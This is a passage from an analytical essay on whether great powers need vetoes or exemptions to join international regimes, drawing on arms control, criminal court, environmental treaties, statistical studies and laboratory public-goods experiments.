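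Japan had reasons to accept a lower limit. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet. The United States could easily outbuild Japan in an open race, so Japan would have done worse without a treaty than with a ratio of 3 to 5. Japan also obtained a promise that the United States and Britain would not add to their fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either fleet to fight near Japan.

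Japan's delegates had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent if it had to, so the American delegation held firm. Without that knowledge, the Americans might have conceded more, so the final ratio owed something to espionage as well as to relative strength.

The treaty stopped the battleship race for more than a decade. Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the total number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, only partly closed this gap. In Japan, many naval officers saw the ratio as a humiliation, and in 1934 the government decided to end it.

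The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934) gives the British foreign secretary's account of a talk that November with the Japanese ambassador in London, Tsuneo Matsudaira. Matsudaira said that Japan wanted a common upper limit and would never build up to it if the other powers accepted one. He said the principle of parity would make a tremendous difference at home. If that was true, Japan would have kept a smaller fleet than the other powers under equal rules, but would not keep the same fleet under unequal ones. There is good reason to doubt it, because in October the Japanese navy had asked its designers for a battleship far larger than the treaty allowed.

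In a formal note at the end of December, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito called for an end to the ratio system and a new agreement that would be "just, fair and adequate". Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, replied that nations were entitled to equal security, which differed from equal armaments because their defensive needs varied. The two positions were hard to reconcile because an unequal limit marked Japan as a lesser power, while an equal one would have given it superiority in its own waters, since the United States and Britain had to spread their fleets over several oceans. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

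Japan's exit doesn't show that the ratio was a mistake, because Japan was also leaving the League of Nations, where its veto gave it formal equality with the other great powers. But the ratio gave Japanese opponents of arms control a grievance that an equal limit would not have given them, and the Americans chose not to soften it. Their negotiator, Norman Davis, said in one meeting that the essential thing was for the Japanese to go home "with nothing in their pockets".

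### The Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, adopted in 1998, set up the International Criminal Court to try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It lets the Security Council refer a situation to the Court, even in a country that has not joined, and suspend an investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time.

The United States had wanted the Security Council to have more power over the Court. A 1994 draft would have barred the Court from prosecuting cases that arose from a situation the Council was handling as a threat to peace, unless the Council agreed. Any permanent member could then have blocked such a prosecution with its veto. Singapore proposed reversing the rule so that the Court could proceed unless the Council voted to stop it. That is now the rule, so a single veto prevents the Council from suspending a case.

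The delegates adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States and China voted against it. Britain and France joined. The United States and Russia signed but later announced that they would not ratify, and China never signed. The United States objected mainly that the Court could try soldiers and officials of non-member countries for crimes committed on a member's territory. An American soldier accused of a crime in a member state could therefore face a trial that the United States could not block.

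The Security Council's powers over the International Criminal Court gave the great powers little reason to join the Court, because a permanent member of the Council can use those powers without joining. The Council referred the conflict in Darfur, Sudan, to the Court in 2005 and the situation in Libya in 2011. Both resolutions protected personnel of other non-member countries from prosecution by the Court if they took part in operations there. The United States, Russia and China can therefore help send other countries' leaders to the Court while staying out of it themselves. Their absence doesn't show that privilege fails to attract great powers, since testing that would require a privilege available only to members.

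The International Criminal Court has about 125 members and has convicted few people. It issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but Mongolia, a member, did not arrest him when he visited in 2024. The same rules bind powerful members such as France and weaker ones such as Mongolia, but in practice a suspect's protection still depends on how powerful his country is.

### Equal limits that great powers accepted

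The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every member. All five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT have joined, along with 188 other states, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Each member has one vote. Countries with large chemical industries get a share of the seats on the 41-member Executive Council, but none of them has a veto or a named permanent seat.

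In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed that the United States keep 2 percent of its chemical weapons stockpile until every country able to make such weapons had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Other governments objected that this would create a class of privileged owners like the one in the NPT. The demand had sounded like a condition for joining, but Bush dropped it in May 1991, and the Senate approved the convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

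Congress then recovered some of the privilege on its own. Its implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate's conditions forbid inspectors to take chemical samples out of the country. Neither provision is part of the convention. Other members could complain, but they have never forced a resolution, so the US privilege is closer to selective enforcement than to an exemption.

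The great powers accepted a total ban on chemical weapons, though they refused one on nuclear weapons, because chemical weapons had little value to a state that could deter attack by other means. Poorer states might have used them to threaten a stronger army. The ban therefore suited the nuclear powers rather well, since a rule that is identical for everyone can still favour the states with a better substitute. Egypt made a related point when it refused to join the ban while Israel was outside the NPT.

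The convention also shows how a regime can act without a great-power veto. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the UN inquiry that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. In June 2018 members of the chemical weapons organisation voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. Russia has stayed in the convention despite these defeats, but Western governments accuse it of poisoning opponents with nerve agents, so its continued membership may not mean that it complies.

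The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had only two parties at first, the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Because the limit was zero for both, the side with more missiles had to destroy more. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could inspect the other. In 2014 the United States began accusing Russia of testing a banned missile, and in August 2019 it left the treaty. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, had built hundreds of missiles in that range.

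New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Both met the limit by the February 2018 deadline. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, which ended inspections, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names the war and American worries about China's nuclear build-up as the main obstacles to extending it.

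Both treaties ran into trouble partly over alleged violations and partly because their limits did not cover a third power. Neither ended because one party demanded a privilege. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, note that China may have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and argue that two-party agreements no longer fit. At the 2026 NPT conference, China said it had no interest in the multilateral talks the United States wanted, because they would shift the special responsibility of the country with the largest arsenal onto others.

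These treaties are evidence against the idea that great powers will accept only rules that exempt them. They are weaker evidence about treaties that include smaller states, because the two countries, though equal to each other, both belonged to the small group that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. Neither had to accept the same limit as a state without nuclear weapons, such as Belgium.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

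At a conference in Oslo in September 1997, governments completed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, where mines helped defend the South, and another for small mines that protect anti-tank mines from removal. It also asked for a nine-year delay for some obligations and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other delegations refused, and the United States left the negotiations. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out of the treaty.

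More than 160 states eventually joined the treaty, including Britain and France. They have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. Recorded casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, then rose to over 6,000 in 2024. The United States did not join, but it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. This may show that a treaty can somewhat change the conduct of a great power that hasn't joined, or the United States may simply have lost interest in the weapon. It supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, which suggests that any influence was limited.

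In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. Each country borders Russia or its ally Belarus, and each said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed its security. Russia was using mines in Ukraine on a huge scale. Finland had joined the treaty only in 2012 and had since destroyed about a million mines. Ukraine, also a member, said in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty doesn't let a state leave during a war.

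Of the nine cases, this one most clearly supports the first step of the realist argument, that a regime fails if the great powers stay out. The regime failed for the states that most needed Russia to join. What the case shows about privilege is less clear, because Finland would have been no safer if Russia had joined with an exemption that let it keep its mines. Norway, which has a short border with Russia, decided to stay in, so a great power's absence doesn't affect every neighbour in the same way.

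### Relief for weaker states

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It gave developing countries that used small amounts ten more years to comply. In 1990 the members added a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for the money. Every country is now a member, and they have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

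The strongest economies thus accepted the heavier burden, though they started with one control privilege. Under the 1987 text, members could tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote only if those in favour used at least half of the chemicals, which gave the United States and Europe extra weight. In 1990 the members replaced this requirement with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. The large users stayed in and later voted for tighter limits. This is a rare case in which we can see what happened after members removed a privilege.

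Kyoto went further by limiting only industrialised countries' emissions in its first round, from 2008 to 2012. In July 1997, before the negotiations finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set limits for the United States without setting them for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, complaining that it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India.

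China was already the second-largest emitter and became the largest around 2006. Its exemption from Kyoto's limits probably helped bring it into the treaty, but also helped keep the United States out. The countries that had limits and stayed in the treaty met those limits as a group, some by buying credits from others, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Kyoto thus had high compliance but low effectiveness.

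The exemptions were only part of the American objection to Kyoto. In "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of what each agreement would do for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency had expected the Montreal limits to cost the country about $21 billion and bring trillions in benefits, so the United States would have gained even by acting alone. Under a leading economic model, Kyoto would have cost it about $325 billion and brought $12 billion in benefits. If these figures are even roughly right, the United States would have disliked Kyoto even if the treaty had limited China's emissions. They also explain why it accepted relief for developing countries in 1987, when those countries used only about 15 percent of the chemicals and had a fixed date for catching up.

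The Paris Agreement of 2015 removed the sharp division between the two groups and let each country set its own target. The United States and China both joined, but the United States has since left twice, most recently in January 2026, so addressing its complaint about exemptions did not keep it in the agreement for long.

### Was privilege necessary or sufficient?

Privilege was not necessary for a great power to join a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty and New START all bound great powers without giving them privileges, and the Montreal Protocol put most of its early burden on them. Privilege was not sufficient either, since France and China stayed out of the NPT for over twenty years despite the exemption it offered them.

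Nuclear weapons are the main exception. No state still determined to keep them has accepted an equal ban. South Africa joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state in 1991, but it had already dismantled its six bombs. This fits fairly well with Morgenthau's view that rules are hardest to enforce when they affect the balance of power. However, New START also affected the balance of power, and its parties kept to equal limits for most of the time it was in force.

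Privilege in control is even rarer in these treaties. The main exceptions are the NPT's rule on amendments and the Council's role in the Rome Statute. One reason may be that all nine treaties let members leave or, in the case of the Washington treaty, give notice after a set date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit terms of a similar group of treaties and found that they mainly regulate withdrawal by a single state and do not set a test for ending the whole agreement. The NPT requires three months' notice, and the INF Treaty required six. A state that can leave so quickly has less need for a veto over future rules, but the drawback is that every other member can leave too.

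### Exemption or equality with a rival

The cases suggest that great powers judge a treaty mostly by how it treats their rivals. The United States and Britain accepted a limit on battleships because it was the same for both. Washington and Moscow accepted equal ceilings on missiles and warheads. The Senate rejected Kyoto in advance because China would have had no limit. In these cases, the strongest state never demanded to be exempt from limits that bound its main rival, perhaps because it knew the rival would refuse.

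Great powers made different demands of weaker states than of each other. The five nuclear powers wanted to keep a weapon that others would renounce, and the United States wanted special rules for its landmines in Korea and its soldiers abroad. So a great power may want both equality with its peers and exemption from the rules that bind everyone else. The NPT and New START together gave the United States and Russia both.

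The state that is behind often has a third preference. In 1934 Japan wanted the same ceiling as the Americans, though it could not have afforded to build up to it. China has refused to discuss nuclear limits while its arsenal is smaller. An equal ceiling of 1,550 warheads would hardly restrain China for several years. A freeze at current levels would make its inferiority permanent, and a proportional cut would also keep it behind, at lower numbers. All three can be called fair, and negotiators tend to choose the definition that suits their own country.

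### Treaties that nobody attempted

These comparisons have a serious weakness because governments choose which treaties to negotiate, and on what terms, with some idea of what will work. If officials think a great power would never accept an equal limit, they may not propose one, and there will be no failed treaty to count. They may also avoid proposing privileges that they know smaller states would reject.

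Suppose governments could consider treaties on twenty subjects. On ten of them, equal limits would require little sacrifice from the great powers, and equal treaties would succeed in eight cases. On the other ten, the sacrifice would be large, and equal treaties would succeed in only one case, while privileged treaties would succeed in four. If governments try equal terms on the easy subjects and privileged terms on the hard ones, equal treaties will succeed 80 percent of the time and privileged ones 40 percent. Privilege will look harmful, even though it quadrupled the chance of success on the hard subjects.

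If officials can also foresee the six failures among the hard subjects and never open talks on them, the record contains four privileged treaties, all successful, and privilege appears to work every time. The underlying facts are the same in both versions, and only the number of failures missing from the record has changed. The sample of nine treaties here has a further bias. Historians remember these treaties, so they are unlikely to be typical even of those that governments did attempt.

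One partial remedy is to look at cases where a great power asked for a privilege and was refused. This happened to the United States three times in the 1990s, over chemical weapons, landmines and the International Criminal Court. It joined the first agreement and stayed out of the other two. Its public demands were about equally firm in all three cases, but equal rules would have restricted it to different degrees. Congress had ordered the destruction of the old chemical stockpile in 1985, before there was a treaty. The army, however, still had plans to use mines in Korea, and the United States had troops in dozens of countries where the Court might claim jurisdiction. With only three cases from one country, other explanations are possible, including changing attitudes in the Senate. But the pattern fits the joining condition from the bargaining models, because the United States stayed out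 after being refused a privilege when the equal rule would have stopped it from doing something it still wanted to do.

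## Statistical studies of treaties and international organisations

Nine treaties are too few to show how often privilege helps or harms a regime. Statistical studies use more cases, such as dozens of organisations or many countries followed year by year. The five most relevant to the dispute between realists and lawyers measure things related to privilege, such as whether a single state can block an organisation's decisions, how much power a regime's supporters have, or how fairly negotiators treated one another. None of them counts vetoes, permanent seats or exemptions treaty by treaty.

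### Why a raw correlation misleads

States choose which treaties to join, so members differ from outsiders even before they join. For example, 80 of 100 countries might have no interest in nuclear weapons, while the other 20 intend to build them. If the 80 join a treaty that changes nothing, and the 20 stay out and build the bomb, the treaty will look completely effective.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the great powers press the 20 would-be builders until all of them join, and the treaty then stops ten of them. Half of the 80 uninterested countries also join. Ten of the 60 members now build the bomb, compared with none of the 40 outsiders. The treaty has halved the number of new nuclear powers, but a simple comparison of members with outsiders would make it look as though the treaty had encouraged them.

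A second problem for studies of privilege is that governments grant special rights for reasons connected with a regime's prospects. If they grant them where cooperation is already hard, a useful privilege will look harmful, as in the earlier example of treaties on twenty subjects. But great powers may also take special rights in regimes that were going to do well anyway, a form of reverse causation. Suppose a great power cares enough about ten subjects to supply money and staff. Regimes on these subjects would succeed in eight cases under equal rules and in seven if the great power had special rights. On ten other subjects, which it neglects, regimes with equal rules succeed in three cases. If the great power demands and gets special rights wherever it supplies money and staff, privileged regimes will succeed 70 percent of the time and equal ones 30 percent. Privilege will look like the cause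 of success, although it reduced the number of successes on the first ten subjects from eight to seven.

Collecting more data does not fix either problem, because a sample of 2,000 treaties chosen in the same way would produce the same wrong answer with more apparent precision.

### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced proliferation

In "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the fact that states choose whether to join the NPT. They counted 13 earlier statistical studies that included NPT membership as a variable. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

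*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated the treaty's effect. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched pairs of cases that were similar in the model, except that only one country had joined. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent a year outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. If those rates held for ten years, about half of the countries outside the treaty would start a weapons programme, compared with about one in nine members.

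Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Few countries have built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful of events can also change the findings. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible statistical one so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

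The same article describes a state that joins the treaty under one government and regrets it under a later one with nuclear ambitions. Leaving would mean expelling the inspectors, which would reveal the plan to countries able to stop it. This matters for durability because a treaty can then restrain a state whose government no longer wants to belong.

The result shows that a treaty with a very large exemption can still achieve much of its purpose, but not that the exemption helped. Every country in the comparison faced the same unequal treaty, as a member or an outsider, so the data include no equal treaty to compare it with. The reasons usually given for the effect don't depend on the exemption either. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* lists two, that the treaty makes other states' conduct less uncertain and that domestic politics reinforces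 it. An equal treaty with the same inspectors could have worked in both ways if it had existed. Realists would say that the exemption made the treaty possible, which the comparison cannot test.

### Enforcement and the size of the negotiating group

The broadest of the five studies is a synthesis of other people's research. Steven Hoffman and colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, under a title that announced that treaties "have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. About 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

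Hoffman and colleagues found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security had no measurable effect. In those five fields, they compared procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. They counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for officials by Poirier and Hoffman, concludes that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

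Enforcement was the only feature that seemed to help, which counts against the Chayeses' expectation that reporting and persuasion would work better than punishment. It also makes a veto over enforcement, like the one the sponsors of the United Nations insisted on in 1945, more damaging, because the veto disables that feature. However, states may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Enforcement would then be a sign of their commitment and not the reason the treaty worked.

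Hoffman and colleagues also found that effects tended to shrink as the negotiating group grew. Poirier said that groups of fewer than about five countries were more successful, and suggested that they may be like-minded from the start or feel more accountable to each other. Poirier and Hoffman add that negotiators often weaken a text to get a large group to agree. The finding about group size fits Schelling's k-groups, but it supports excluding most countries, which is a different kind of inequality from privilege within a treaty. A treaty among four countries can give all of them identical rights.

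The method has two limits that matter here. First, to combine studies of subjects as different as child labour and pollution, the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A large value can come from a large effect or from a small effect in a very large sample, so the results are a better guide to how consistently treaties worked than to how much they changed. Second, the review could use only treaties that someone had already studied statistically, and it includes no two-party treaties, such as New START.

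Selection probably explains some of its stranger results. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments, like the reluctant joiners in the example above, sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

### Power in environmental regimes

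A regime may do better when the states that want it to succeed are strong. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) examined this in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, using two databases that separate research teams had built from case studies and expert judgements. The Oslo-Seattle database covers 14 regimes, including two that are not environmental (nuclear non-proliferation and satellite communications), and the International Regimes Database covers 23. Both teams divided regimes into components and periods, which gave 37 usable cases in the first database and 172 expert assessments in the second.

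Their measure of power concerns "pushers", the states that lead in creating and implementing a regime. The table gives average partial correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. Each is the average of several correlations, calculated by holding one other factor constant at a time.

| Factor | Changed behaviour (Oslo-Seattle) | Solved the problem (Oslo-Seattle) | Compliance (Regimes Database) | Problem improved (Regimes Database) |
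|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushers have more power | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Majority voting, not consensus or unanimity | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Members' interests conflict sharply | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Members understand the problem poorly | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

In the Oslo-Seattle data, powerful pushers were associated with larger changes in behaviour. In models that included several factors at once, one step up the power scale multiplied the odds of a good result by between 2.1 and 2.9, though only one of the three estimates was statistically significant. None of the estimates for solving the underlying problem was significant. In the Regimes Database, the correlations with power were negative, but mostly too weak to distinguish from chance.

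One problem is that experts disagreed about who was powerful. Pushers had the advantage in 42 percent of cases in one database and 70 percent in the other. Even for regimes in both databases, when the two teams disagreed, the Regimes Database team usually rated the pushers as stronger. If specialists cannot agree on who is powerful in a single fishery or river, the correlations deserve little weight. The 172 assessments also contain much less information than 172 independent ones would, because many concern parts of the same regime and most parts have two assessments.

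A great power can push for a regime, as the United States did over the ozone layer, or hold it back, as it did over Kyoto. The first database's positive result for the power of states pushing for a regime therefore supports a modest version of hegemonic stability theory, in which a strong state that wants a regime can make it work, but it does not show whether that state needs special rights.

The figures on voting are more directly relevant to vetoes. Many regimes that needed consensus or unanimity worked, and as a group they did only slightly worse than those that voted by majority. Among consensus regimes whose problems improved considerably, experts credited the regime with a very strong influence in 26 percent of cases and a significant one in another 44 percent. Giving every member a veto seems to do less damage than critics of the Security Council might expect, at least in environmental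 matters, where members rarely need to use force against one of their own.

Breitmeier and colleagues also found that regimes that mainly enforced their rules did about as well as those that relied on help and persuasion. This disagrees with the synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues, perhaps because the synthesis measured what treaties provide, while Breitmeier and colleagues relied on experts' views of how regimes operate. Earlier work with the Regimes Database found that neither the Chayeses' account nor that of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explained the pattern of compliance. It gave the most weight to incentives, institutional design, the rule of law and legitimacy, which partly supports the lawyers' view.

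Such correlations can be misleading. In one odd result, problems improved less under legally binding rules than under non-binding ones, with an average correlation of −0.27. This could mean that binding rules work less well, or that governments insist on them for the problems they find hardest to solve.

### Organisations free from state control

*Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), by the political scientist Ranjit Lall, blames member states for the poor performance of international organisations, whereas critics often blame officials who pursue their own budgets and influence. Lall argues that governments set up an organisation for a common purpose but are then tempted to use it for national ends. An organisation should therefore perform better if it has what he calls policy autonomy, the ability to choose problems and measures without interference. Autonomy is higher when officials set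 the agenda, when decisions need only a majority and no single state can block them, and when some of the money comes from non-governmental sources.

Lall collected ratings of 53 organisations from evaluations by five donor governments, and surveyed officials at every organisation to learn how it worked in practice. Performance meant achieving stated objectives, controlling costs and responding to the people and groups affected. Lall predicts that performance is strongly linked to autonomy in practice but only weakly to autonomy under formal rules, because governments can get around those rules. He reports evidence for this from the ratings and from a comparison of two food organisations.

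The World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization both have nearly universal membership, a governing body elected from about a quarter of their members, and around 4,000 staff. Yet among fifty organisations in the British and Australian ratings, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average score and the Food and Agriculture Organization the fifth-lowest. Unequal voting rights cannot explain this gap. Nor do they seem to prevent success, since the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development were among the better performers and both give more votes to countries that hold more shares.

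Lall measures whether any one state can block a decision. This measure treats a veto that every member has under consensus the same as one reserved for the strongest states, so it cannot separate the harm done by vetoes from the harm done by privilege. Lall has since singled out powerful states, saying in a University of Oxford announcement of a later book that institutions can be effective only if powerful members are kept from capturing them for narrow foreign policy ends.

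Autonomy and performance may each affect the other. An organisation that does good work attracts private donors and partners, which raises its measured autonomy. Governments may also leave a successful organisation alone and interfere in a failing one. The ratings reflect the views of a few rich donors at about the same time, and most of the organisations provide aid or services. An aid agency that ignores a great power may lose some of its budget, but an arms control agency may lose access to the weapons it is supposed to inspect.

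Lall's finding is compatible with the Oslo-Seattle result. A strong state may help a regime when it shares the regime's goals and harm it when its goals differ. If so, the effect of a veto depends on how long its holder will continue to share those goals, which none of these data can predict.

### Fair procedure in arms control talks

Only one of the five studies, *Bargaining over Weapons* (2014), measured fairness directly. In it, Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman compared ten two-party and ten multilateral arms control negotiations. They distinguished procedural justice, which includes open dealing and a fair hearing, from distributive justice, which includes equal or proportional shares in the terms of an agreement. Procedural justice had a strong effect on the effectiveness of the two-party talks but not of the multilateral ones. Most of this effect came from half of the two-party cases.

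This result is nearly the opposite of what would support the fairness argument. The lawyers were mainly concerned with the many states that must follow rules made by a few, and those states take part in multilateral talks. In two-party talks, each side can prevent an agreement by walking out, so each has reason to treat the other decently. The result fits the treaty cases, where great powers demanded equality with their rivals.

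But with only ten cases, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to pass the usual significance test, so fairness could have had a moderate effect in the multilateral talks without the correlation being statistically significant. Causation may also run the other way, since negotiators who can see that a deal is close may find it easier to be fair.

The measured outcome is also narrower than the word "effectiveness" suggests. *Negotiating effectively*, Albin and Druckman's companion study of environmental talks, defined it by how many parties and issues an agreement covered, how comprehensive it was and how quickly the parties reached it. An agreement could score well on all of these and still collapse within a year. Albin and Druckman did examine durability in earlier research on peace agreements, and found that agreements lasted longer when their terms followed principles of equality. But parties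 to a civil war live in the same country and cannot simply stay out of the settlement as a great power can stay out of a treaty.

### Which steps of the realist claim the studies test

The evidence bears mostly on the last step of the realist argument, that other states accept privilege and the regime still achieves its purpose. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate supports the claim that the regime still achieves its purpose for one treaty. Lall's work gives a reason to doubt that claim for organisations that strong members can steer. Neither shows whether the other states accepted the privilege willingly, because the data don't distinguish states that comply under pressure from states that think the rules are justified.

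None of the five studies tests the first step of the realist argument, that a regime fails if the great powers stay out. Testing it would require comparing similar regimes with and without great powers. The finding that small negotiating groups have an advantage doesn't test it either, since a group of four might contain every great power or none.

These studies are even less able to test the second and third steps, that great powers can do without a regime and that only privilege brings them in. No study measured what a great power could expect outside a regime. The samples, like the nine treaties, also leave out agreements that nobody attempted. Albin and Druckman come closest to a test because they treated the extent of agreement as an outcome, but they did not examine whether a veto or an exemption would have changed it.

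A direct test would record which special rights each great power requested in a negotiation, which it received and whether it joined. Researchers could then compare refused requests with granted ones, as the previous section did for three American requests in the 1990s. Even a much larger sample would be biased, because other governments are more likely to refuse a request when they think the great power is bluffing. The refusals would therefore include disproportionately many cases in which the great power was willing to join on equal terms.

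## Laboratory experiments and opinion surveys

Researchers can rarely use treaty records to compare the same regime with and without a privilege. In a laboratory, they can run one negotiation many times and change only the rules. In a survey, they can randomly assign people to read descriptions of slightly different treaties. These methods are better for identifying causes, but the participants are volunteers playing for small sums or members of the public answering questions, so we may learn little about governments from their choices.

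### The public goods game

Many of these experiments use the public goods game. Each player in a small group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing.

Suppose four players have 20 points each and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6. Every point in the pot then returns 0.4 to each player, so a player who puts in a point loses 0.6, but the group gains 0.6. If all four put in everything, each ends up with 32. If one keeps everything while the others put in everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24. Selfish players would put in nothing and keep their 20 points.

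Real players usually give more than this at first, but they give less as the rounds go on. In one set of groups playing with these numbers, the average contribution fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the twentieth.

### Leaving one member free

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let some groups create an institution that forced its members to contribute. Of the 164 people they recruited at the University of Amsterdam, 88 played this version, in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, players first said whether they were willing to join. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered and voted on whether to create the institution. If the vote was unanimous in favor, each member had to put all 20 of their points into the pot, and together they paid a fee of 2 points. Players who had not volunteered paid no fee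 and could keep their points.

Each point in the pot paid every player 0.4 points in half of the groups and 0.65 points in the other half. The table shows what players would earn if outsiders contributed nothing, and how often the volunteers approved the institution.

| Payment per point | Volunteers | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 of 4 | 15.0 | 36 | 3% |
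| 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.4 | All 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 | 25.0 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 of 4 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | All 4 | 51.5 | – | 91% |

Three volunteers usually refused to go ahead. If players cared only about their own earnings and expected nobody to contribute without an institution, the three would always have gone ahead, because each would have earned more than 20. Of the institutions that groups created, 83 percent included everyone at the lower payment and 68 percent at the higher one.

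Kosfeld and colleagues think the players disliked inequality. In their model, a player who earns less than others subtracts part of the average gap from her own earnings. With three members and a payment of 0.4, the outsider earns 20.7 points more than each member, so a member's average gap with the three other players is 6.9 points. She gains 3.3 points from the institution, so she rejects it if a point of that average gap bothers her about half as much as losing a point of her own, which seems quite possible. At the higher payment, a point of the gap would have to bother her more than twice as much as losing a point of her own, yet volunteers still turned down 63 percent of the three-member institutions.

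Players may have refused partly because they lost less by refusing than it seems. When no institution formed, they still contributed voluntarily, on average 4.2 points at the lower payment and 8.5 at the higher one. At those rates each would earn about 22.5 and 33.6 points, so a player who turned down a three-member institution gave up less than 1 point in the first case and about 5 in the second. Players may also have refused in order to get the holdout to join in the next round, when the same four people met again. The share of institutions that included everybody did rise during the experiment.

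This is the strongest laboratory evidence against exemptions, and the bargaining explanation makes it more relevant to treaties, since second-tier states might also reject an unequal regime in the hope of getting an equal one. But the exempt player was no stronger than the others and had no better outside option, and the group could manage without that player's contribution. Nobody in the experiment could therefore claim, as a great power can, that the regime would fail unless they got an exemption.

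Insisting on equality also meant that groups often failed to create an institution. They succeeded in only 43 percent of the rounds at the lower payment and 61 percent at the higher one. Groups with the option to create one still contributed more on average than groups that never had it. They contributed 10.6 points instead of 5.0 at the lower payment, and 14.1 instead of 12.4 at the higher one, though the second difference could be due to chance.

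### One member with more to gain

Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, tested Olson's idea that a group does better if one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. They put 81 people into groups of three for ten rounds, again with 20 tokens each. In the equal groups, each token in the pot paid 0.5 to every member. In the others, one member chosen at random received 1.5 per token and so profited from every token he or she contributed. In some groups, after seeing what the others had contributed, a member could also punish someone by spending one token to take three away from them.

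| Average per round | Equal groups | Groups with a high-benefit member |
|---|---|---|
| Total contribution (of 60), no punishment | 12.6 | 26.0 |
| Total contribution (of 60), with punishment | 47.2 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary member's earnings, no punishment | 22.1 | 28.5 |
| Ordinary member's earnings, with punishment | 23.7 | 24.2 |
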